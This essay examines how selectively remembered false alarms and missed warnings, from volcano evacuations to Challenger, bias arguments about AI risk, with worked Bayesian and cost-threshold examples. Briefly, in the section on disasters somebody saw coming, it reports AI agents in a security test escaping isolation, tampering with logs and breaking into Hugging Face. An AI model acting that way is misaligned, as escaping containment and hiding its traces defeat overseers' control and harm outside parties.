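# False alarms, missed warnings and the lessons drawn for AI risk

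## False alarms, missed warnings and what gets remembered

People deciding whether to act on a warning often look back at how earlier warnings turned out. This is common in the debate about risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers list predicted catastrophes that never came and others reply with disasters that experts saw coming while officials did little. Someone who studies only cases in which an urgent threat estimate was wrong may expect the next one to be wrong too.

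Someone who reads a collection of urgent estimates that turned out to be wrong will probably conclude that a new one is wrong too. But the collection contains only mistakes because the person who compiled it left everything else out, so it can't show how often urgent estimates are mistaken, however many cases it includes. It can show how people came to make those mistakes and what the consequences were, which is useful. Collections of ignored warnings that came true have the same limits.

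Two facts sort any past warning: whether the threat was real, and whether people acted.

| | People acted on the warning | People did not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat was real** | Averted threat: the eruption at Rabaul, Papua New Guinea, 1994 | Missed warning: the mudflow at Armero, Colombia, 1985 |
| **The threat was not real, or was far smaller than claimed** | False alarm acted on: the evacuation in Guadeloupe, 1976 | False alarm ignored: a Soviet missile alert, 1983 |

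A false alarm, then, is a warning of a threat that was not real or was far smaller than claimed. A missed warning is one that was available beforehand, concerned a real threat, and met with people who ignored it, discounted it or did not pass it on. An averted threat is a real threat that did little harm because people acted. (Acting does not guarantee that. People sometimes heed a true warning and lose badly anyway, and those cases sit in the top left cell without being averted threats.)

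### Three volcanoes and a missile alert

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to shake more often in 1975 and erupted unexpectedly on 8 July 1976. Experts predicted that a much more violent eruption would probably follow, and the prefect, who represents the French state on the island, ordered people to leave. *La Grande Soufriere*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the number evacuated at 72,000 and describes a bitter public quarrel between two scientists. Claude Allègre wanted people moved as a precaution, while Haroun Tazieff held that the volcano was harmless. The volcano erupted again on 30 August, far more weakly than Allègre's side had predicted, and nobody died. *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision*, a case study of the evacuation, reports that farming and tourism suffered heavy losses, evacuees were away from home for months, and there was looting.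 It also describes a political fight between the prefect and his opponents, and another between two groups of scientists.

The opposite error occurred nine years later at Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. Scientists who studied it in 1985 recognised that an eruption could melt the ice and send mudflows, known as lahars, down the valleys onto several towns, but they could not say when. The government worked hard on the problem from September but would not accept the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. On 13 November a modest eruption melted part of the ice, and the mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. According to *Volcano Watch*, a United States Geological Survey column, the mudflows took about two hours to arrive, which was long enough for people to reach higher ground. *Learning From Experience*,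 a teaching page from UCCS, a university in Colorado, adds that townspeople had heard about the eruption but did not know what a lahar was or where to go.

The same page contrasts Armero with Rabaul, where people knew the danger and had an evacuation plan. When the volcanoes beside Rabaul erupted in September 1994, most residents had already left. Ash wrecked much of the town, but few people died.

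In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the signal to be a malfunction. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

### Which cases people hear about

People don't hear about these four kinds of case in proportion to how often they happen. After a disaster, governments and scientific academies investigate, as the US government did after Pearl Harbor and September 11, and investigators look for a warning that somebody failed to heed. They are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The 1985 hazard studies look like a clear instruction to evacuate Armero now that mud has buried the town, but an official reading them that October had only a forecast with no date.

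People criticize costly false alarms instead of investigating them. A hotel owner in Guadeloupe who lost a season's income knew exactly how much the warning had cost and had no benefit to weigh against that loss.

An averted threat leaves much less behind than one that strikes. If people prepare and little harm follows, the danger seems to have been small, a mistake that emergency planners call the preparedness paradox. One example is the long argument over whether Y2K, the computer date problem of the year 2000, was ever serious. Counting the damage cannot settle such an argument, because both sides expect little damage. Settling it requires working out what would have happened without the preparations.

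People mostly forget false alarms that were ignored, because no one lost anything and so no one has a grievance or a reason to write a history. People remember Petrov because a different decision might have started a nuclear war, but few false alarms have such high stakes.

Selective memory does not obviously make the public too dismissive of warnings. When people forget threats that were averted, warnings look less reliable than they are. The distortion is greater if people remember those threats as false alarms, because successes are then counted as failures. Forgetting false alarms that nobody acted on has the opposite effect, because it removes failures from the record. The conspicuous cases also have opposing effects, since disasters encourage people to heed warnings while expensive mistakes encourage them to dismiss them. Which effect is larger probably depends on the field and on who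 is remembering.

Careful institutions also compile unrepresentative collections of cases, and the bias is not always in the direction that worried AI researchers complain of. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a series on hazards such as lead in petrol and mercury. Most of its cases are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency acknowledged that the first volume, with 14 case studies, had not analysed regulation that later proved unnecessary, and it set out to fill that gap in the second. Editors and advisers picked the topics, which is a sensible way to find instructive cases, but a reader who took them for a fair sample of all warnings would expect most warnings to be true.

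This problem is called selection bias, the error that arises when the way cases enter a sample depends on the outcome being studied. Such a sample can't supply the base rate, which is the share of all comparable warnings that turned out to be right. The base rate also depends on which past cases count as comparable. This set of cases is called the reference class, and there is more than one defensible way to choose it. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, part of a National Research Council study of the Ruiz disaster, reports that the volcano had roughly ten major eruptions in 10,000 years, the last of them in 1595. A Colombian who compared 1985 with the years anyone could remember had no disaster to go on, but would have worried a good deal more after comparing Ruiz with other restless volcanoes under ice.

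The study's main point here is that experience with disasters shapes how people judge future risk, and Colombians had no recent experience of this kind of disaster. They had hardly any experience of volcanic false alarms either. The expected consequences of an unnecessary evacuation were enough to make officials dread a false alarm, even without a series of them at home. This is weak evidence against explaining every failure to act by the lessons people drew from earlier mistakes.

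Three days after the eruption, Colombia's communications minister announced on national radio and television that Ruiz had erupted again and told people living along the rivers to leave their homes. The Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* reports that she was wrong. After 23,000 deaths, an official might understandably broadcast a warning before checking it, but this is only one episode, and confusion may explain it as well as any change of attitude.

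### A false alarm is not the same as an overreaction

The evacuation of Guadeloupe was a response to a false alarm, but that alone doesn't make it an overreaction. A response is an overreaction if the losses it causes are out of proportion to the threat, whether or not the threat was real. The fair way to judge this is by what people could have known when they decided. *Improving crisis decisionmaking at times of uncertain volcanic unrest*, a later account of the same crisis, describes how officials have limited information and little time, and must keep losses down, including those from needless evacuation.

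An action threshold is the probability of a threat above which a given response is worth its cost. If an evacuation costs a hundredth of the losses an eruption would cause, and would prevent all of them, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of an eruption is above one in a hundred. An official who follows that rule well may order dozens of evacuations that turn out to be unnecessary before one saves a town, and none of them need be a mistake. But if false alarms make people less willing to respond to later warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, the official has to weigh that harm too.

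People can also overreact to real threats. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and some serious critics who accept that terrorism is real still think the American response was out of all proportion to it. Readers can learn something from such a history about the harm responses can do, but much less about how often warnings are true.

### What people warn of in AI, and what they want done

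By late 2026, the warnings come from the heads of AI companies as well as from their critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He was writing after a summer in which AI agents attacked outside companies during tests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, went further and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030, according to *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* in The New Indian Express. Some scientists reject the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in the progressive news site Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence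 (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) is coming, and that the danger lies in the people who control the software.

The proposed responses range from doing almost nothing to a complete halt. President Trump is at one end. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

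A slightly stronger measure is to build the means of slowing down before anyone has to use them. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) describes a July petition in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to do this. Amodei's September essay also proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

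Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants the law to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. By the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for a law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his scheme would let the government block models it judges unsafe and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on capability limits and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. The Straits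 Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say where the first limit should be.

Others want a prohibition. The public statement in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* would keep one in place until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in force, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had so far done little about AI. Democrats have since won the midterm elections,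 but Trump still opposes broad restrictions. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues for prohibition now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Perhaps most bluntly, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian told his followers in November that companies should stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China.

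"Inaction" here means that a developer or a government rejects or delays a particular response from this range, so the same person can be active on one response and inactive on another. Amodei wants evaluators, audits and speed limits, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The action thresholds also differ. Giving evaluators access requires little sacrifice and makes sense even if the danger is fairly unlikely, whereas a worldwide halt gives up a great deal and needs a higher probability, or a worse catastrophe, to justify it.

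### The claim to test

Some people who worry about AI suspect that the usual stock of historical lessons works against them. Their suspicion contains three claims:

1. People learn about past threats mainly from overreactions.
2. This distorts their estimate of new threats, so that they think a danger less likely or less serious than the full record would warrant.
3. Because of the distortion, they act less than they otherwise would.

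Any of these could fail on its own. Whether people learn mainly from overreactions depends on what they read, remember and cite, and the attention that disasters receive is a reason to doubt it. Even people who read mostly about overreactions might not change their estimates of how likely a threat is. Someone who knows how an author picked the cases can allow for the selection. Someone who reads about excessive responses to real threats may judge the odds as before but act less often, because they now require a higher probability before acting.

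The link between how people estimate a risk and what they do about it is the hardest to observe. Amodei takes the danger seriously but opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Opposing a pause therefore does not by itself show that someone has learned the wrong lesson from history. A fair test would compare what otherwise similar people chose to do after seeing different sets of cases. It would also need some standard for the right estimate, because people who start out too frightened may judge a threat more accurately after reading about a few false alarms.

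## Arguments from past alarms and past disasters in the AI debate

In the AI debate, the arguments from failed alarms and from missed warnings each have a bad version and a better one, and critics usually respond to the bad one.

### Alarms that came to nothing

Listing failed alarms was already a standard reply to warnings of extinction from AI in 2023, when those warnings first got wide attention. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that AI would save the world. He traced the fear that technology will rise up and destroy its makers back to the myth of Prometheus. He wrote that fire can burn down cities, but that the myth leaves out how it also kept people warm and made civilization possible.

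Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in a public debate the same month. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once worried train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. His opponent Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, objected that no earlier technology could design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier.

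The argument came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, backed him. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (Science and Culture, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Some commentators then wrote of a 10 percent chance, treating his minimum as an estimate.

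In a column for GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer cited past alarms about new technology as a reason to doubt warnings that AI will end humanity. He recalled the scribes who smashed early printing presses, the newspapers that worried about radio keeping children "at the jazz rate forever", and the fear that television would rot people's brains. He also argued that Coxon gave a vague answer when asked how AI would end humanity, and that companies about to sell shares to the public gain from making their products sound all-powerful. Bremmer still expects AI to cause serious crises, and he wants an independent international body, something like a central bank, to govern it.

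Unlike Bremmer, James A. Lewis argues from failed alarms to inaction in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong", and his examples include famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He thinks the many norms drawn up for responsible AI are unnecessary at best, and that at worst, if they became law, they would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

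The political scientist John Mueller gives the most formidable list of past alarms in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells said that the end of life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 the prominent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau said that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Later alarms concerned Japan, China and terrorism, and when those subsided, Mueller writes, "cosmic alarmists were left with AI". His list is harder to dismiss than LeCun's because most of its entries are predictions of enormous ruin, some of them from people who had spent their careers on the subject.

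### Why repeated failure might matter

An argument about how alarms spread is better than any list. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a magazine essay from April 2026, begins with nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to destroy civilization. It accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. But it argues that so many predictions have spread through society in such similar ways that there is a common pattern behind them, whatever the merits of any one.

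If the public would fear some technology in any given decade, whether or not a dangerous one existed, then the public's current fear of AI is very little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

Other sceptics give reasons why such a pattern would continue. Lewis says that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) suspects that people in the industry warn of doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because investment follows attention. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* says that people began predicting AI doom just as demand for climate alarm collapsed. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball blames alarm about AI on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, which he thinks the industry has exploited.

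The commercial motive is the least convincing of these. Companies have used fear to sell things, as Thomas Edison did in the 1880s when he was selling direct current and campaigned against the dangers of alternating current, his rival's product. But AI companies that talk about extinction are talking about their own products, and some of the people who give these warnings, like Coxon, have just given up their jobs.

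Mueller also complains that today's forecasters are more careful than Morgenthau, whose unqualified prediction damaged his credibility as the years passed. If humanity is still here in ten years, Mueller says, those who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can claim "that they were 90 percent right". He's correct that survival would hardly count against them, since they consider it the most likely outcome, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

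### What the lists leave out

The usual objection to LeCun's examples is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that got through some filter as if they were all the cases. Writing, printing, trains and computers are on his list because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. The list leaves out passenger airships, because the warnings about them were right, and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. It therefore supports only the claim that people overestimate the risks of technologies that later prove safe, which is close to true by definition. To apply that claim to AI, one would already have to know that AI is safe.

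LeCun's defenders could answer that regulation eventually makes most technologies safe and will do the same for AI. This is more reasonable, though it leaves open whether rules like those written for other technologies will work on AI. It also changes the argument, because if past technologies became safe through regulation, then many of the old alarms were about real threats that were averted, and the people who raised them deserve some of the credit.

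In 2024 the same dispute broke out over coffee. A social media thread recounted how people had once feared it, and offered this as a reason not to fear AI. An opponent can reply with tobacco or leaded petrol just as fast, and the exchange goes nowhere, because each side went looking for its example. History contains thousands of past worries. A person who sets out to find a mistaken one is certain to succeed, so the listener learns almost nothing when he produces it. A case picked at random would tell the listener slightly more. (Coffee isn't even a good example. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did go on to plan revolutions in them.)

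The same flaw affects a favourite story on the other side, told by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a decent warning against total certainty, but few people claim to be totally certain that superintelligence is impossible. Someone searching for experts who wrongly called a thing impossible will always find one, and will pass over the experts who rightly said the same of perpetual motion machines.

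These objections address the examples of coffee and the printing press, but not Palladium's argument, which is about predictions that technology will destroy civilization. None of those predictions has come true, so the essay can't have left out any correct ones.

However, the failure of every past prediction of apocalypse is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone reading a list of these predictions lives in a world where none of them came true, even if several of the dangers were serious. If civilization faced five independent threats, each with a one in ten chance of destroying it, it would still survive about 59 percent of the time.

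Some of the predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Lewis thinks that nuclear war once posed a real existential threat and that dismantling warheads reduced it, which makes it closer to an averted threat than to a false alarm. Mueller quotes with approval a New York Times editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." That may well be true, and it is a reason to expect restraint to work, but society still has to decide on it. Palladium credits the fear of another war after 1918 with inspiring the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, and says some of the pessimists correctly predicted the bombing of cities.

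The stronger argument still supports a narrower claim, that public fear, magazine covers and the number of worried people are probably poor evidence that AI is dangerous. Judging how poor would require comparing the failed alarms with ones that proved right, such as those about tobacco. If both kinds spread in the same way, how an alarm spreads doesn't show whether it is right. The argument also doesn't apply to evidence independent of public opinion, such as what AI agents do in tests.

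Mueller's complaint about 10 percent forecasts applies to any probability given for a single event. Ten more years of survival wouldn't refute someone who had said one in a thousand, and would only slightly favour that person over Hubinger. It makes sense to judge both numbers by the reasoning behind them and by how well the forecasters predict smaller things. Predictions about particular AI models are better evidence than Morgenthau's example of whether anyone in the AI debate has a good record on smaller things.

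### Trains, electricity and a particle collider

People who worry about AI also reply that earlier technology panics were different because they were not expert warnings of extinction. The investor Sarah Guo told a conference in December 2024 that everything from trains to electricity had once seemed like the end of the world, but it is hard to find anybody who thought trains would wipe out humanity. Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and railway by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage.

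When electric power was new, people feared electrocution, and they had good reason to. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the tangle of wires above a New York street while a crowd watched, and New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables.

A historical essay in Palladium also counts against the claim that every new technology brings a fear of doom. It finds no popular dread of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even in the decades when trains and electric light were changing daily life in the cities. The closest thing was a worry that Britain's coal would run out, which was confined to intellectuals.

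The Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, provoked a prediction that the Earth would be destroyed. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole. But he was not a specialist, and specialist physicists told the public there was no danger. AI is different because the specialists disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect, while LeCun thinks such fears are overblown.

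So the reply works against the examples of trains and electricity, but less well against Mueller's list, because Morgenthau was an expert who very confidently predicted a catastrophe. His subject was politics, though, and he was wrong about whether governments would use nuclear weapons on each other, while physicists were right about what the weapons could do. Estimates of extinction from AI within a decade depend both on what AI systems are capable of and on how companies and governments will respond. If the nuclear case is any guide, AI researchers may deserve more trust on the first question than on the second.

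### Disasters that somebody saw coming

In September 2026, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told NBC that evidence of AI systems acting on their own deserves to be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before September 11, according to The Indian Express (2026). He had in mind an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents, meant to be isolated during a security test, talked to each other on an unauthorised message board, tampered with logs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

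The argument depends almost entirely on the July incident. September 11 is a reminder that a government can receive signs of danger and not act on them, but it can't show that the incident is such a sign. The intelligence reports of 2001 look more urgent in hindsight, and nobody knows yet what will follow from the July incident. In making this comparison, Harris assumes that the threat is real, much as LeCun assumes in his that it isn't.

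Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, compared AI to Covid in *Something big is happening in AI*. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed slightly odd. He wrote that the entire world had changed about three weeks later, and that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

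He was writing mainly about jobs. AI had taken over the technical part of his work, and he expected law, finance, medicine and other office work to follow, probably within one to five years. He advised readers to pay for the best AI tools, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about debt. None of this advice was for governments. An argument from a missed warning can thus lead to private preparation, while an argument from a failed alarm can lead to a call for regulation, as Bremmer's does.

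Shumer's essay drew a great many responses, some of which criticized its Covid comparison. Coogan rejected the comparison in the title of his response, *AI Is Not Covid*. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted that AI now does complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argued that the analogy is flawed because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules, all of which slow it down.

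Pavón raises a good objection to the idea that most office work could change as suddenly as life did in March 2020. The objection is weaker against the danger Harris described, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before anyone had bought them.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, relies much less on history. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already treat possible heart attacks this way, accepting many false alarms to miss as few real cases as possible. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he thought its writers could not have been sure enough to justify that advice.

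He illustrates the rule with ships' captains who ignored iceberg warnings and with the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol supplied the elastic seals, called O-rings, in the shuttle's booster rockets. The day before the January 1986 launch, its engineers argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died.

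Price acknowledges that the Challenger case differs from AI. The engineers had designed the system they were worried about, which gave them a stronger claim to expertise than anyone has about an AI system that doesn't exist yet. NASA also had a procedure for hearing their concerns, even though it failed, and AI had nothing comparable in 2023. The largest difference is that Challenger put seven lives at risk, while an AI catastrophe could put eight billion at risk. This makes the comparison less close but strengthens his argument, because his rule depends on the size of the loss.

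Challenger is a selected case too, but the shuttle risk estimates from that period can be checked against the later flight record. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. If the engineers were right, a shuttle would come home safely 99 times out of 100, and a sound warning would look like a false alarm nearly every time. Two of the program's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were close. Forecasts of human extinction have no such record, which is why Mueller's complaint about the 10 percent figure is hard to settle.

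Price's rule works better as a reason to investigate a technology than as a reason to give it up. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. No developer could show that a new and poorly understood technology meets that standard, so requiring it before going ahead would amount to a ban. The standard is much easier to accept as a reason for looking carefully. Physicists did look into the black hole claim, and they could then explain why nobody needed to worry.

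Both sides cite some of the same events, so the lesson of a list depends on how its author classified the cases as well as on which ones he picked. Lewis counts as a failed alarm a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, because Covid killed 7 million over three years (estimates based on excess deaths are much higher). Shumer treats the same pandemic as the perfect example of a danger that people laughed off. Mueller lists terrorism among the threats that faded, while Harris cites September 11 as a case where a warning deserved more attention. Science and Culture uses both kinds of example within a few paragraphs. It notes that the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, has not reached midnight since 1947, and then that the United States suffered badly for ignoring Islamist terrorism.

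### How common each argument is

Nobody seems to have counted how often people in the AI debate appeal to false alarms and how often to missed warnings, though two systematic reviews come fairly close.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, about 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts and only 19 percent were about facts. Two common arguments did not appeal to past alarms or disasters. Ten speakers made a leading optimistic argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Twelve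 made the pessimistic argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans.

The guests appealed to history more when they discussed jobs, where optimists often said that new work had always replaced the old. But LeCun also used history to argue against catastrophe, telling Fridman that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in a continuing game of cat and mouse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in a separate interview that there is no second chance with an existential risk. LeCun's argument is much better than his one about trains because he identifies what protected people in the past, and an opponent can ask whether it would protect them again.

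Koçak and colleagues sort premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, so their figures don't separate appeals to past alarms from appeals to past disasters. Their data also come from guests on a single podcast, who are an unusual sample of the people who argue about AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the lessons are cautionary, usually about policies that failed. A typical example is the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The review groups the works by the problem they address and how they use the analogy, but does not record whether they treat nuclear fears as justified. It excludes works that make no recommendations for governing AI,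 so it would not have included a column like Mueller's.

Without a count, there is no good evidence that most of the past cases people cite in the AI debate are failed alarms. The columns of September 2026 do lean that way, but their writers were answering a sudden burst of warnings, and a sceptic answering a warning will naturally cite one that failed. Even a careful count would not show whether remembering failed alarms led Lewis to doubt the danger or whether his doubt brought those alarms to mind.

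## What a one-sided set of cases can show

Suppose that over several decades experts issue 70 urgent warnings, 10 of them right and 60 wrong. (The numbers are invented because real ones are hard to find.) Suppose also, for simplicity, that each of the 10 real threats ends in a disaster. The base rate of correct warnings is 10 in 70, or about 14 percent.

Three people write about these warnings. One collects overreactions to false alarms, and another collects disasters that somebody had predicted. The third runs an archive and tries to be fair, but disasters leave more records than false alarms do, so her archive includes all ten disasters and only 30 of the 60 false alarms.

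| Who is counting | Right | Wrong | Share that seem to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the full record | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| The collector of overreactions | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| The collector of disasters | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| The archivist | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The two collectors can't improve their figures by finding more cases, but the archivist can correct hers if she knows her retention rates, meaning the fraction of each kind of case that reached her files. She divides each count by its rate, so 10 disasters divided by 1 is 10, and 30 false alarms divided by one half is 60, which gives the original 10 in 70. To correct the odds, she needs only the ratio of the two rates. If disasters were twice as likely as false alarms to reach her, the odds in her files (1 right to 3 wrong) are twice the true odds (1 to 6), no matter how many cases of both kinds she lost.

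She doesn't know the retention rates, however. If only a quarter of the false alarms reached her, her 30 represent 120, and the base rate is below 8 percent. If all of them reached her, the base rate is 25 percent. The collectors can't even calculate a range like this. The collector of overreactions, for example, would have to divide zero real threats by a retention rate of zero, which is undefined.

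Retention rates also don't help with misclassified cases. If five of the 60 supposed false alarms were really averted threats, then 15 of the 70 warnings were right, or 21 percent. The archivist could recover every missing file without finding this out.

### Why ten examples can be worth nothing

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should change someone's mind. The person multiplies their starting odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

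A reader may be unsure whether 60 of the 70 warnings were wrong or only 35. A sceptic shows her ten false alarms. If he went looking for ten, he would almost certainly have found them under either hypothesis, since even 35 is plenty to choose from. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and his list shouldn't change what she believes.

He could instead have written all 70 warnings on slips of paper and drawn ten from a hat. The chance that all ten would be false alarms is about 19 percent if 60 of the 70 warnings were wrong, and about 0.05 percent if 35 were. Drawing ten false alarms would therefore favor 60 over 35 by a likelihood ratio of roughly 400, enough to settle the matter for almost anybody. The ten stories could be the same as before, but they are now strong evidence because he drew them at random. People who cite history in an argument rarely mention how they chose their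 cases.

The argument over coffee in 2024 went nowhere for this reason. An opponent who answers the sceptic with ten disasters does no better, because he could find ten even if 60 of the 70 warnings were wrong.

The ratio is close to 1 but not exactly 1, because a list does prove that the cases on it exist. Someone who believes that there have been only five false alarms in history has to abandon that belief when she sees ten. Weak examples in a determined sceptic's list may also be informative, since they suggest that he ran out of good ones. A search that could have found either kind of case provides much stronger evidence. If someone checks every warning that one agency issued in a decade and finds only false alarms, readers should take the result seriously.

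The same reasoning applies to a single new threat. A sceptic could list the old false alarms whether or not AI is dangerous, so the list doesn't help anyone find out whether it is, but evidence about the threat itself can. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 6 that the threat is real. If inspectors then find something four times as likely to turn up when the threat is real as when it isn't, the odds become 4 to 6, a probability of 40 percent. The base rate is a sensible place to start for someone who knows nothing else about a warning, but people usually have some other information.

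### When a warning is worth acting on

Even the correct probability doesn't settle what to do. A response is worth taking when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. The expected saving is the probability of the threat, times the loss, times the share of that loss which the response prevents. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

Action threshold = cost of the response ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented)

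Suppose each real threat in the example would cause a loss of 20 units, and a response would prevent half of it, saving 10. If the response itself causes a loss of 1 unit, it is worth taking whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1 divided by 10, or 10 percent. If a more drastic response causes a loss of 4 units, the probability has to be above 40 percent. At a base rate of 14 percent, officials should take only the first response.

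Officials who take the cheap step after all 70 warnings spend 70 units and save 100, so they come out 30 units ahead even though they act needlessly 60 times. Officials who take the drastic step every time spend 280 units to save the same 100. A drastic step might well prevent more than half of the loss, but even if it prevented all of it, the threshold would be 4 divided by 20, or 20 percent, which is still higher than the base rate.

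The collector of overreactions thinks warnings are never right, so he rejects both steps and gives up the 30 units. The collector of disasters thinks they are always right and so takes the drastic step every time. The archivist believes 25 percent of warnings are right, which is nearly double the true figure, but she still correctly takes the cheap step and rejects the drastic one. Her error would change her decision only for a response with a threshold between 14 and 25 percent, such as one costing 2 units.

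A person can learn a badly slanted version of history and still make the right decision. Anyone who suspects that stories of false alarms have made governments passive about AI needs to show both that the stories were slanted and that they shifted someone's judgment enough to change a decision.

The formula leaves out any harm that needless responses do by making people less willing to respond next time. If each did half a unit of such harm, 60 of them would do 30 units and exactly cancel the gain from the cheap step. It therefore matters a great deal whether the cry-wolf effect is real and how large it is. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which officials often have.

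### What the false alarms have in common

Someone trying to explain a large collection of false alarms may notice that nearly all of them received excited newspaper coverage, and conclude that such coverage is the mark of a false alarm. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

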